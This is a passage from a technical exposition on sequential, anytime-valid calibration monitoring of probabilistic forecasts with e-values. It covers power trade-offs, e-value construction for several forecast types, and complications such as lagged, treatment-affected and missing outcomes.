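The formula ignores how far the e-value jumps past the threshold, so actual averages are a little higher. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, checked the formula on a similar problem, testing a fair coin against one that lands heads 65% of the time. With a threshold of 20, the formula predicts an average of 65.6 tosses, and the average over 200,000 simulated runs was 68.2.

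Individual runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 53 tosses. For the interval example, the theory gives a standard deviation of about 60 forecasts. Five misses at the start would set off the alarm within a week. Half of all alarms come by the 55th forecast, but about 23% of monitors have still not raised an alarm after 100 forecasts.

A fixed binomial test needs about 69 cases to detect 80% coverage with 80% power, according to the usual normal approximation. An exact calculation gives 78, because the number of misses has to be a whole number. The monitor's average wait of 68 forecasts before an alarm is close to 69 only by coincidence, since an average wait and the sample size for 80% power are different measures. By its 69th forecast, the monitor has raised an alarm only about 62% of the time.

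For a fairer comparison, give both methods the same 100 forecasts, true coverage of 80% and an alpha of 5%:

| Method | Chance of detecting the fault |
|---|---|
| Binomial test, once, after 100 forecasts | 87% |
| Evidence reaches 20 at any time up to forecast 100 | 77% |
| Evidence is at least 20 at forecast 100 | 64% |

The monitor's power is ten percentage points lower than the binomial test's, but it often finishes early, using about 60 forecasts on average where the binomial test always uses 100. A team that reads only the monitor's final value waits for all 100 forecasts and misses every case in which the evidence passed 20 and then fell back below it. The binomial test is the better choice for a team that will look only once.

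### Where anytime validity costs power

The monitor in the example did well because its alternative, 80% coverage, was exactly right. In practice the team has to guess, and a poor guess can cost far more than ten points of power. Compare the original monitor with one built to detect 85% coverage, in which a hit multiplies the evidence by 17/18 and a miss by 1.5. The table gives the approximate number of forecasts before an alarm:

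| True coverage | Monitor built for 80% | Monitor built for 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68 | 85 |
| 85% | 780 | 245 |
| 87% | May never raise an alarm | 1,000 |

Here the milder alternative is the safer choice. It needs 17 more forecasts if coverage is 80% but over 500 fewer if coverage is 85%.

According to the general rule given by Polson and colleagues, the growth rate is the distance from the truth to the null hypothesis minus the distance from the truth to the alternative. Both distances are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the truth is closer to the null hypothesis than to the alternative, the evidence shrinks even though the null hypothesis is false. For the monitor built for 80%, this happens whenever true coverage is above about 85.5%. At 87%, the monitor has less than a 40% chance of ever raising an alarm, whereas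 the one-sided binomial test will detect the problem with enough cases.

A monitor can estimate its alternative from past outcomes, but it loses power because the early estimates rest on little data. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, compare methods for detecting a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in the mean of 100 normal observations. The ordinary test has 91% power. A sequential likelihood ratio has 79% power if the size of the shift is specified in advance, but only 47% if it is estimated as the data arrive.

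Even so, Koning and van Meer argue that sequential testing need not reduce power if the maximum sample size is fixed. Their method starts from an ordinary test and tracks the probability that this test will reject at the end if the null hypothesis is true. For example, the earlier binomial test on 100 intervals rejects if there are at least 16 misses. For a calibrated forecaster, the probability of rejection is 4.0% before the first forecast. If 12 of the first 50 outcomes are misses, the test will reject after only 4 more in the remaining 50, so the probability rises to 75%. It reaches 100% at the 16th miss, and the team can reject then without waiting for the remaining outcomes. After 100 forecasts, the result is always the same as that of the original test.

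The running value is a test martingale except that it doesn't start at 1, so Ville's inequality still applies. A team that rejects as soon as the value reaches 0.8 has a false alarm rate of at most 4.0%/0.8 = 5%. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) also bases its sequential decisions on the outcome of a planned test. In one comparison, power was 0.90 for the planned test, 0.91 for the new method and 0.44 for a standard e-process. Across a range of common tests, matching the planned test's power took only about 2% more data.

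These results weaken the case for e-values when a team knows how much data it will collect. A simulated clinical trial by Sokolova and Sokolov also weakens it. The trial had up to 200 patients in each arm, 20 planned looks and a target false alarm rate of 2.5%. Repeating an ordinary test raised the false alarm rate to 13–15%. Among the valid methods, O'Brien–Fleming-type thresholds had 86.1% power and an e-process had 72.3%, and both used about 140 patients per arm on average when the treatment worked. In a simulation with continuous monitoring instead of 20 looks, the e-process had the higher power.

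The methods are also more closely related than their terminology suggests. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that tests built from a sequence of e-values are formally equivalent to adaptive clinical trial designs, which let researchers change the sample size in response to the data. With a fixed alternative, as in the interval example, the monitor is Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s without the lower boundary at which Wald's test stops and accepts the null hypothesis. Arnold and colleagues consider such rigid stopping rules undesirable for monitoring forecasts. A weather service, for instance, keeps issuing forecasts whatever the test concludes.

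An e-process can limit the probability of a false alarm on an open-ended stream however many times the forecaster is checked, which a planned test can't do. This protection reduces power, so a planned test or alpha-spending will usually detect more miscalibration when the review has a known end date.

### What high and low evidence mean

Suppose the evidence reaches 25 in March and falls to 3 by June. The March alarm still counts, because Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the evidence ever reaches 20. The fall may mean that the forecaster has improved, or that a run of misses in March was partly bad luck. Waiting to see whether the evidence stayed above 20 would reduce the test's power without strengthening its guarantee.

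To report such a result as a p-value, Sokolova and Sokolov divide 1 by the highest evidence so far, which gives 0.04 here. This p-value remains valid however often the team looks, but the team still has to choose its alpha in advance. The highest value is not an e-value, because a gambler can't go back and stop at the peak. A team that wants to multiply its evidence by another study's must therefore use the value at the time it stopped, which is 3 if it kept going until June.

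Low evidence is harder to interpret. After 20 forecasts it may only mean that there is too little data, but later it may mean that the forecaster has a fault the monitor wasn't built to find. Intervals that cover 98% of outcomes are badly calibrated, but they produce so few misses that the evidence shrinks almost three times as fast as for a calibrated forecaster. Intervals that cover 87% also tend to push the evidence towards zero, but more slowly.

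A team that wants positive evidence of adequate coverage has to reverse the test, as with a validation set. Sokolova and Sokolov do this in clinical trials, with a second e-process against the hypothesis that a treatment has a worthwhile effect. In the interval example, a second monitor can use the reciprocal factors, 9/8 for a hit and 1/2 for a miss. Their mean is at most 1 whenever coverage is 80% or less, so this monitor tests the claim that coverage is at most 80%. If the forecaster is calibrated, its e-process takes about 82 forecasts on average to reach 20. The team can then reject that claim with a false alarm rate of at most 5%, but it can't conclude that coverage is 90%, because a forecaster with 86% coverage would eventually pass this test too.

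## How to build an e-value for calibration

The monitor for 90% intervals divided the probability of each outcome at 80% coverage by its probability at 90%. The same method works for other kinds of forecast. Before each outcome arrives, the team chooses a probability distribution that describes the miscalibration it suspects. Once the outcome is known, the team divides the outcome's probability under that distribution by its probability under calibration.

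The ratio is an e-value whichever distribution the team chooses. To find its expected value under the null hypothesis, we multiply the ratio for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability under the null, which is the ratio's denominator, and add the results. The denominators cancel, leaving the sum of the chosen probabilities, which is 1. The choice of distribution therefore affects only the test's power, which *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) identifies as the practical challenge.

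### Forecasts of quantities

For a temperature forecast, the team works with the PIT value, z. Calibration implies that z is uniform, with a density of 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. Dividing by 1 changes nothing, so the e-value is simply the height of the chosen density at z. Arnold and colleagues suggest a beta density:

E = z^(a−1) × (1 − z)^(b−1) / B(a, b)

The constant B(a, b) makes the area under the curve equal to 1. If a and b are both 1, the density is flat and the evidence never changes. Values below 1 give a U shape, which suits an overconfident forecaster, and values above 1 give a hump. Unequal values can give a slope, which suits a biased forecaster.

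The team rarely knows a and b in advance. Arnold and colleagues considered the choice that performs best in the worst case, but if a and b can take any positive values, that choice is the flat density, which always gives an e-value of 1. They therefore estimate a and b by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the past PIT values most probable.

Suppose this morning's estimates are a = b = 0.5. Temperatures with a real spread about 1.55 times the stated one would produce roughly this shape. The density is then 1 / (π√(z(1 − z))), and the forecast with a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 3°C could lead to these factors:

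| Maximum temperature | PIT | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 23°C | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 14°C | 0.02 | 2.13 |

If the evidence was 3 yesterday and today's maximum is 14°C, the evidence rises to 6.4. The team then adds today's PIT value to its record and re-estimates a and b for tomorrow. If the density stayed at a = b = 0.5 and described the outcomes correctly, the evidence would take about 12 forecasts to grow from 1 to 20.

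The monitor must bet on each outcome before using that outcome to update its estimate. Polson and colleagues simulated tosses of a fair coin with a monitor that included the latest toss in its estimate before betting on it. This monitor raised a false alarm in 22.5% of runs, compared with 4.2% for one with a fixed alternative and the same threshold of 20.

A beta density can't follow a PIT histogram with several humps. Arnold and colleagues' kernel version places a small bump at each past PIT value and averages the bumps, so it can approximate any shape. It requires more decisions, including the width of the bumps and a correction for bumps that spill past 0 or 1. The corrected density may not integrate to 1, so they rescale it. The beta version was more powerful in their simulations of simple bias and spread errors, but the kernel version did better on real weather forecasts, whose PIT histograms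 had more complicated shapes.

### Ensemble forecasts

Weather centres often issue an ensemble, a set of perhaps 20 to 50 simulations that start from slightly different conditions. The team replaces the PIT with the outcome's rank among the ensemble members. An ensemble of 20 has 21 possible ranks, from below every member to above every member. If the ensemble is calibrated, each rank has probability 1/21, so the e-value is 21 times the probability that the alternative gave to the observed rank.

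The team can estimate that probability from past frequencies, adding one artificial observation to each rank. If the outcome fell below every member on 15 of the first 100 days, the estimate for that rank is 16/121, and another such day multiplies the evidence by 2.8. A rank that has never occurred gets an estimate of 1/121, so its first occurrence multiplies the evidence by 0.17.

This method needs many observations because it estimates 21 separate frequencies. The beta-binomial distribution, a discrete version of the beta, has only two parameters, so each observation also informs the estimates for other ranks. With both parameters set to 0.5, an outcome below all 20 ensemble members multiplies the evidence by 2.6, and one in the middle multiplies it by 0.65. Arnold and colleagues recommend the beta-binomial version unless the sample is large or there are few possible ranks.

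### Yes-or-no forecasts

Let p be the stated probability of an event such as rain or default, and q the probability under the alternative. The e-value is

- q / p if the event happens
- (1 − q) / (1 − p) if it doesn't

The stated probabilities cancel as before, so the e-value has a mean of q + (1 − q) = 1 if the forecaster is calibrated. Henzi and colleagues note that essentially every e-value for a single yes-or-no forecast has this form, so the only decision is how to choose q.

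Suppose a lender suspects that the true odds of default are 1.5 times its model's stated odds. A stated probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 1.5 gives 1 to 6, so q is 1/7, or 14.3%. A default then multiplies the evidence by 1.43, and a repayment multiplies it by 0.95. If the suspicion is correct and every borrower has a stated probability of 10%, it takes about 330 borrowers to raise an alarm.

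If the event's true probability is π, the mean factor is

1 + (π − p)(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

This is above 1 exactly when π and q lie on the same side of p. A monitor that bets on more defaults than the model predicts therefore has no power to detect a model that predicts too many.

An alternative that is too extreme makes the evidence shrink even when it is on the correct side of the null hypothesis, as happened with the interval monitor at 87% coverage. Polson and colleagues simulated a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. The null hypothesis was 50% and the alternative was 80%, so heads multiplied the evidence by 1.6 and tails by 0.4. The average logarithm of these factors is −0.154, so the evidence typically shrinks by about 14% per toss. None of the 500 simulated runs reached the threshold within 300 tosses. The mean evidence still grows by a factor of 0.55 × 1.6 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 1.06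 per toss, but only because a few extremely rare sequences with many heads produce enormous evidence.

An alternative of 55% would have worked, but only after about 600 tosses. Polson and colleagues recommend spreading the bet over a range of alternatives. For example, the gambler can put 50 cents on 80% and 50 cents on 55%, and let each half grow or shrink separately. The total capital is then the average of the two evidence processes. This protects the gambler against a bad guess but can take more tosses. If 55% is correct, its process must reach about 40 for the average to reach 20, which takes about 740 tosses instead of 600.

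### Averaging and multiplying e-values

The average of several e-values is also an e-value, no matter how they depend on one another. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so it can't exceed 1 if none of them does. The weights may differ, but the team must choose them in advance.

For e-values to be multiplied, each must have a mean of at most 1 given everything that went into the earlier ones. Next-day forecasts meet this condition if they are calibrated at every step, but forecasts for several days ahead may not, because their outcomes overlap.

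Suppose a team monitors 90% temperature intervals in two neighbouring cities. A heatwave can push both temperatures out of their intervals on the same day. In the extreme case, the intervals always hit or miss together, so both cities have the same factor each day and multiplying them gives its square. For a calibrated forecaster, the mean of that square is 0.9 × (8/9)² + 0.1 × 2² = 1.11, so the expected evidence against it grows by 11% a day. The team can average the two cities' evidence instead of multiplying it.

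Taking the larger of two e-values is also invalid. Polson and colleagues give the example of two gamblers who bet on a fair coin, one staking everything on heads and the other on tails. After one toss, the richer gambler always has twice the starting capital.

A team that monitors ten coverage levels can keep a running product for each and average the ten. If the evidence at the other nine levels is negligible, the faulty level's product must reach 200 before the average reaches 20. In the earlier example with 80% coverage, this would take about 120 forecasts instead of 68. A Bonferroni correction would also require one product to reach 200, so the average never raises the alarm later than Bonferroni would. It can raise the alarm earlier if several levels have accumulated evidence.

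The team should usually average the running products instead of averaging the factors each day and then multiplying. Suppose it wants to detect 90% intervals that cover either 80% or 98% of outcomes. Averaging the two factors each day is the same as betting on 89% coverage, which is close to the nominal 90%. If the true coverage is 80%, the alarm then takes about 300 forecasts. Averaging the running products takes about 83, because the bet on 98% can lose no more than its half of the starting capital.

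Published tests of quantile forecasts, which give only selected points of the distribution, use both kinds of average. Arnold and colleagues average two e-values at each step, one for outcomes that are too high and one for outcomes that are too low. *Bet on Features* (2026) averages two running products. Arnold and colleagues' method loses less than the 80%-or-98% example suggests, because they estimate both alternatives from the data. If all the errors point one way, the test bets little in the other direction, so the e-value for that direction stays near 1.

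**Subgroups.** *Bet on Features* distinguishes calibration overall, with respect to one feature of the cases, and with respect to a set of features. The last is the strongest claim, so evidence against calibration for any feature in the set is also evidence against it. A team that monitors traffic forecasts could bet that speeds will be lower than predicted at 8 a.m. and higher at noon. Errors that cancel in the pooled data would then add to the evidence at both times. The team must choose its subgroups and bets before it sees the outcomes, because picking the subgroup with the most evidence afterwards means taking the maximum.

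When a forecast covers many quantities at once, an outcome has no obvious rank. An ensemble forecast of wind speed across Europe, for example, has thousands of values for each time. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) reduces each simulated wind map and the observed one to a single number, then ranks the observed number among the simulated ones. The number might be the average wind speed, the variance across the map, or a measure of how similar neighbouring points are. Each summary gives its own rank e-value. Because all the summaries describe the same outcome, the safe way to combine their e-values is to average them.

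The choice of summary determines which faults a monitor can find. In one of Allen and colleagues' simulations, the forecast maps had the wrong pattern of variation because of a 25% stretch in one direction. Six summaries did not reveal the error in 10,000 forecasts, but a seventh, which compares variation in different directions, revealed it clearly.

### An e-value alternative to the Hosmer–Lemeshow test

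Henzi and colleagues let the data choose q for yes-or-no forecasts, which removes the arbitrary grouping of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test:

1. Draw half of the test cases at random and fit an isotonic regression, the rising step function described earlier, to their stated probabilities and outcomes.
2. Use the fitted function to find a recalibrated probability q for each case in the other half.
3. Calculate the yes-or-no e-value for each of those cases and multiply them.
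4. Repeat with new random splits and average the results.

The splits share data, but this doesn't matter because averaging is valid under any dependence.

If no borrower on one step of the fitted function defaulted, q would be 0 on that step, and a single default there in the other half would make the whole product zero. Henzi and colleagues prevent this by adding half a default and one borrower to each step. A step with no defaults among 40 borrowers then has a q of 0.5/41, or 1.2%.

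They also describe an ideal version that takes the cases one at a time, recalibrates on all the earlier ones before each bet, and averages the result over every possible order. They prove that, with enough data, this version detects essentially any miscalibration, even if the true frequency falls as the stated probability rises. But it is impractical, because even 20 cases have more than 2 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. The practical version with random splits keeps the guarantee against false alarms but not the guarantee of power.

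In simulations by Henzi and colleagues, the forecaster was a logistic model, and the true relationship sometimes had a curve that the model couldn't represent. With 1,024 to 8,192 test cases and a nominal alpha of 5%, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected calibrated forecasts 4.5% to 6.2% of the time. The e-value test rejected them at most 1% of the time, but it had less power. With more than about 2,000 cases, it could reliably detect errors that the literature classes as slight. When it used the true probabilities instead of estimates, its power was similar to that of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, so most of the loss of power comes from having to estimate q.

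They don't regard the lower power as a problem, because the Hosmer–Lemeshow test often rejects acceptable models in large samples. This is a weak defence, because low power can hide harmful errors as well as harmless ones. Setting a tolerance instead lets the team decide which errors to ignore.

The credit card data show what the new test gains. For the 6,000 test cases, Henzi and colleagues report these results:

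| Forecasts of default | E-value | Hosmer–Lemeshow p-values |
|---|---|---|
| Original logistic model | 7.0 × 10²⁸ | 0.00 |
| After isotonic recalibration | 20.04 | 0.00 to 0.91 |
| After recalibration averaged over 100 resamples | 6.14 | 0.00 to 0.53 |

Both tests clearly reject the original model. For the recalibrated model, the e-value is just above 20 and depends on the random splits. Even with 10,000 splits, repeating the calculation with different random numbers gave e-values from about 16 to 27, so the random numbers could still determine whether the test rejects at the 5% level. The corresponding p-values range from 0.04 to 0.06, a far narrower range than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test gave, but a team should still fix the random seed before it sees the result.

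This test is for a fixed set of cases. In a stream, cases arrive in order, so a monitor can recalibrate on all earlier outcomes and bet on the next one. The product of the e-values is a test martingale even if the cases depend on one another. Henzi and colleagues leave a proof of its power to future work.

### One-sided claims and tolerances

A tolerance or a one-sided claim enlarges the null hypothesis, so the e-value must have a mean of at most 1 for every forecaster the team considers acceptable. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2022) compares competing forecasts of yes-or-no events and includes a result that solves this problem. If the null hypothesis is that the event's probability is at most p, the e-value that grows fastest against a chosen higher probability uses p, the boundary of the acceptable range, in its denominator.

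For 90% intervals with a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the boundary is 88%. With an alternative of 80%, the factors become

- 0.80 / 0.88 = 0.91 for a hit
- 0.20 / 0.12 = 1.67 for a miss

Their mean is exactly 1 at 88% coverage and lower at any higher coverage. If the true coverage is 80%, an alarm now takes about 116 forecasts instead of 68. To also detect intervals that are too wide, the team can run a second monitor with a boundary of 92% and average the two running products.

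PIT values also allow one-sided tests. Suppose a flood agency worries only about river levels that turn out higher than forecast. Its null hypothesis is that PIT values tend to be no higher than uniform ones. Arnold and colleagues prove that a density gives a valid e-value for this hypothesis only if it never falls as z rises. Such a density gives the largest e-values for high PIT values, so the expected e-value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. A U-shaped density would also give large e-values for low PIT values, and could raise a false alarm about a forecaster who only overestimates the river level.

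Arnold and colleagues choose the density by finding the rising step function, or a smooth equivalent, that makes the past PIT values most probable. The team uses the same method to test for overconfidence alone, applying a rising density to Valentin's folded PIT values, which are largest when outcomes fall in either tail.

### Practical failures

If the accumulated evidence reaches zero, it stays there whatever the later outcomes. This can happen with a kernel density estimate if a PIT value falls far from all earlier ones. Arnold and colleagues prevent it by replacing the e-value E at step t with 1/t + (1 − 1/t)E, so at step 50 even the worst outcome leaves 2% of the evidence accumulated so far. The constant term 1/t is larger at the start, when the estimates are least reliable.

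PIT values of exactly 0 or 1 have zero probability under calibration, but rounding produces them in most real datasets. A beta density can be zero or infinite at these points, so a single such value breaks the estimation of a and b. Arnold and colleagues leave these values out of the estimates and set their e-values to 1, which doesn't affect the false alarm rate. But a value of exactly 1 may also come from an outcome far above the entire range of the forecast distribution, and this rule discards that evidence. A team that uses the rule should count the discarded cases and examine them separately.

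Estimates from very few outcomes can also lead to overly risky bets. Arnold and colleagues set the first 10 e-values to 1 for the beta and kernel versions and start betting after that. They wait for 20 observations with the beta-binomial version because its estimates sometimes diverged with only 10. The monitor can't raise an alarm during this warm-up period, however bad the forecasts are.

If the forecaster is calibrated, the estimated density is usually almost flat after the warm-up, so the evidence declines slowly. A steep fall often means that the miscalibration has changed. For example, forecasts that were too warm may now be too cold, while the estimated density still reflects the old error.

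## Late outcomes, affected outcomes and forecasters that adapt

The monitors described so far assume that each outcome arrives before the next forecast, that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, and that the forecaster doesn't adapt to the test. When one of these assumptions fails, a monitor can lose its guarantee against false alarms, or keep it but detect very little.

### Outcomes that arrive late

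Lag is the number of time steps between a forecast and its outcome. At a lag of 1, the team knows Wednesday's outcome before it bets on Thursday's. At a lag of 2, the forecaster issues Thursday's forecast on Tuesday, before anyone knows Wednesday's outcome. A storm that nobody foresaw on Tuesday can cause errors in the forecasts for both Wednesday and Thursday.

Arnold and colleagues define a forecaster as calibrated at lag h if each PIT value is uniform given only the PIT values that were available when the forecaster issued the forecast. A calibrated forecaster can therefore make correlated errors on forecasts less than h steps apart.

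The team therefore can't multiply the e-values. Suppose a forecaster issues 90% intervals two days ahead and each misses 10% of the time, but a miss on Wednesday raises the chance of a miss on Thursday to 50%. With the earlier factors of 8/9 for a hit and 2 for a miss, Thursday's factor has a mean of 1.44 after a Wednesday miss. Over all outcomes, the product of the two days' factors has a mean of 1.05, which is above 1, so the product is not an e-value even though the forecaster is calibrated.

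Arnold and colleagues instead split the forecasts into h interleaved sequences, where h is the lag. At a lag of 3, the first sequence contains forecasts 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second starts with forecast 2, and the third starts with forecast 3. Within a sequence, each outcome arrives by the time the forecaster issues the next forecast, so the product of the e-values is a test martingale. They estimate the alternative separately in each sequence and average the h products.

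On a date fixed in advance, this average is an ordinary e-value, and the team can reject calibration if the average is at least 20. Continuous monitoring is harder because some bets are always pending. A team could stop while the average is high and the latest weather already suggests that the pending bets will lose. Arnold and colleagues prove that the average keeps its guarantee if the team waits another h − 1 steps after deciding to stop and includes the outcomes that arrive.

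To raise an alarm immediately, the team has to use a higher threshold. It records the highest value each product has reached, averages these peaks, and raises the alarm when the average reaches e·ln(h)/α, where e is the constant 2.718. The reciprocal of each peak is a valid p-value for its sequence, and the factor e·ln(h) comes from a theorem on combining p-values that may depend on one another in any way. For an alpha of 5%, the thresholds are:

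| Lag | e·ln(h) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no correction | 20 |
| 3 | 2.99 | 60 |
| 6 | 4.87 | 97 |
| 12 | 6.75 | 135 |

The shortage of data in each sequence delays detection even more than the higher threshold does. With monthly forecasts made twelve months ahead, each sequence receives one outcome a year. When true coverage is 80%, the interval monitor needs about 68 forecasts to reach 20, so a single sequence would take about 68 years. If the e-values in a few sequences happen to grow quickly, they can raise the average sooner, but the monitor will still detect only severe faults within a useful time. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* uses this rule for horizons of up to twelve months and acknowledges its lower power.

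Another correction, from Henzi and Ziegel's earlier work, multiplies the current average by the smallest factor that any pending bet could still produce. For the interval monitor that factor is 8/9, so the threshold rises only from 20 to 22.5, whatever the lag. Arnold and colleagues warn that the correction can be very conservative when the chosen density comes close to zero. A hump-shaped beta density falls to zero at both ends, which would reduce the corrected evidence to zero. A team can avoid this by betting only half its capital each time. Every factor is then at least 0.5 and the threshold is at most 40, but the evidence grows more slowly.

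Overlapping forecasts cause the same problem for a fixed test. The tester can keep only every h-th forecast, which makes the PIT values of a calibrated forecaster independent but discards most of the data. The tester can also calculate the averaged e-value once, on the planned date, without the e·ln(h) correction.

### Outcomes that depend on one another

Lag is a separate problem from serial dependence, the tendency of outcomes close in time to resemble each other. For example, wet days cluster even when every forecast is for the next day.

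In the earlier rain example, a forecaster who gives a 65% chance of rain after wet days and 15% after dry ones is calibrated at every step. Each e-value then has a mean of 1 given the past, so the monitor's false alarm rate stays at or below 5% no matter how strongly rainy days cluster. Arnold and colleagues show that, at a lag of 1, calibration at every step makes the PIT values independent even when the outcomes are not.

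The forecaster who says 30% every day is calibrated only on average. A binomial test on one year of these forecasts assumes that days are independent, so it uses a standard deviation of 8.8 for the number of wet days. Because wet days cluster, the true standard deviation is about 15.2. A test with a nominal alpha of 5% would therefore wrongly reject calibration on average about 26% of the time.

A monitor that bets on a 65% chance of rain after wet days and 15% after dry ones also raises an alarm about the constant forecast after about 25 days. That alarm is correct because the monitor tests calibration at every step.

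### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a hospital's model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of septic shock, and 40 of them would develop it without extra treatment. The alerts lead doctors to treat 60 of these patients, which halves their risk, so about 28 patients develop septic shock instead of 40. A binomial test would give a p-value of about 0.02, and a monitor would accumulate evidence that the model overstates the risk. But the model was right about the risk without extra treatment, and the hospital prevented about 12 cases by acting on its predictions.

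This effect appears only in data collected after the hospital introduced the alerts, whether the hospital uses those data for monitoring or for a new validation test. Doctors will already have treated some patients in an earlier validation set, but on their own judgement.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, monitor only the patients who received standard care, because treatment did not alter their outcomes. These patients are mostly low-risk, so overall measures such as the error rate would change whenever doctors changed whom they treated. Feng and colleagues therefore monitor how often the event occurs at each stated risk. This works under either of two assumptions:

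- **Conditional exchangeability.** Among patients with the same stated risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. If doctors also use other information, such as a blood test, the monitor must have it too and compare patients who match on both.
- **Constant selection bias.** Doctors may use information that the monitor lacks, but the resulting bias must not change. Suppose that patients with a stated risk of 40% would have an event rate of 40% without treatment, but doctors pick out the sicker ones, so the rate among those left untreated is 30%. If the untreated rate later rises to 35%, the monitor can infer that the rate for the whole group has risen by 5 percentage points.

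If conditional exchangeability holds, the team can also use the yes-or-no e-value from the previous section, giving each treated patient a factor of 1 and betting as usual on the others. Assuming only constant selection bias isn't enough for this, because the untreated patients' event rate would differ from the stated risk even if the model were calibrated. That assumption lets a team detect a change in calibration but can't show that the model was calibrated to begin with.

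Another approach is to weight each untreated patient by the inverse of their probability of going untreated. Feng and colleagues reject it because the false alarm guarantee requires exact weights, and nobody can predict how doctors' trust in a model will develop. If doctors treat nearly everyone with a high stated risk, the few they leave untreated would also receive very large weights.

Their own monitor is a cumulative sum chart, which adds up departures from the model's initial calibration and compares the total with a simulated threshold. It uses alpha-spending over a planned period and requires that nothing change while an initial group of patients is observed. In simulations, the false alarm rate was too high when this group was small and approached the 10% target as the group grew.

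Some faults are also harder to detect when high-risk patients are missing from the data. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a stated risk above 50% and almost no one below it. This treatment pattern substantially delayed detection when the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, because those patients were no longer in the data. When the change was as large among low-risk patients, the doctors' trust in the model had little effect on detection. Where it is ethical, a hospital can withhold the model's advice for randomly selected patients to keep some high-risk cases in the data.

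The assumption of constant selection bias is most likely to fail when the model deteriorates, because doctors who notice may rely more on their own judgement, which changes which patients go untreated. In one simulation, this change coincided with the deterioration and partly hid it, reducing power by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider that timing unlikely, since doctors would have to know exactly when the model began to fail.

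They also replayed data from 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea after surgery. Monitoring began in December 2019, with a permitted false alarm rate of 20%. The chart started to rise in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery and may have affected their health, but the anaesthesia department had also changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The study counted patients as treated if they received at least two such drugs, so the new practice may have changed who counted as untreated. The alarm is good evidence that something changed, but it doesn't establish that the model's calibration was the cause.

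### Outcomes that are missing

Some teams want a warning before any outcomes arrive. A lender that waits a year to learn about defaults still sees new applications every day. A label-free monitor checks those applications and the model's predictions for signs of a problem. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that labels are usually unavailable when a team has to decide whether the data have shifted, and that what a monitor can detect without labels depends on its assumptions.

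Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, developed a monitor that estimates how often a model makes large errors:

1. Train a second model on labelled data to predict the size of the first model's error from the inputs.
2. On other labelled cases, choose a cut-off above which the second model flags a case as a likely large error.
3. During use, track the share of flagged cases and raise an alarm if it rises by more than the sampling error and a chosen tolerance.

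The threshold uses a confidence sequence, a set of confidence intervals that all hold simultaneously with a stated probability, so the team can check the results at any time. But the false alarm guarantee also requires that the share of cases flagged wrongly does not rise during use. Suppose the second model correctly flags 8% of the labelled cases as large errors and wrongly flags another 2%. If it later flags 15% of cases in total, the monitor allows for 2% wrong flags and calculates that large errors have risen to at least 13%. If wrong flags have instead risen to 7%, large errors are still at 8% and the alarm is false.

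The team can't check this assumption without labels. Amoukou and colleagues tested it on four datasets by training models on data with certain groups of cases mostly removed, then gradually reintroducing those groups. They chose cut-offs at which fewer than 20% of flags were mistakes. After the shift, the share of mistaken flags was almost always below 25%, but it sometimes reached 40%.

In a larger test, they trained a model in each US state to predict whether a person's income exceeded $50,000, then applied it to other states and years. Their monitor gave useful warnings, but it detected only 48% of the shifts that increased the error. About 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which tracked the average predicted error, detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

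None of these monitors can detect a change that leaves the inputs and predictions unchanged. In a recession, borrowers with the same incomes and credit histories may default twice as often. The lender's model would become badly miscalibrated, but a label-free monitor would receive the same data as before. Until the lender has data on defaults, neither a larger sample nor a better algorithm can reveal the change.

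The monitor tracks large errors rather than calibration. If a lender starts receiving more applications with a default risk near 50%, the model will make more large errors even if every stated probability is correct. Amoukou and colleagues suggest that a well-calibrated yes-or-no model's own probabilities could serve as the error signal, by flagging those near 50%. But this assumes the model is calibrated, which is what a calibration monitor is meant to check.

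*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes that class proportions may change but the cases within each class look the same as before. If defaulters' loan applications still resemble those of earlier defaulters, an increase in such applications indicates a rise in defaults. This inference fails if a recession produces defaulters whose applications look safe.

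When outcomes arrive late, a monitor that works without them can provide an early warning, but a team still needs the outcomes to test calibration. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which Amoukou and colleagues extend, uses outcomes and needs no assumption about how the data shift.

### Forecasters that can pass without knowledge

Regular retraining already makes a forecaster respond to its past results. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 observations after a large shift. After a small shift, it often restored calibration before the monitor had enough data to detect the problem, and fewer than half the runs raised an alarm. Retraining prevented these alarms by improving the forecasts, but a forecaster can also pass a calibration test without learning anything about the events it predicts.

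A forecaster who states a single probability each day can't guarantee calibration. If it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. But in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses probabilities at random can become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather. Gupta and Ramdas, in *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022), describe the usual opponent in this problem, who sees everything the forecaster does except the random draw.

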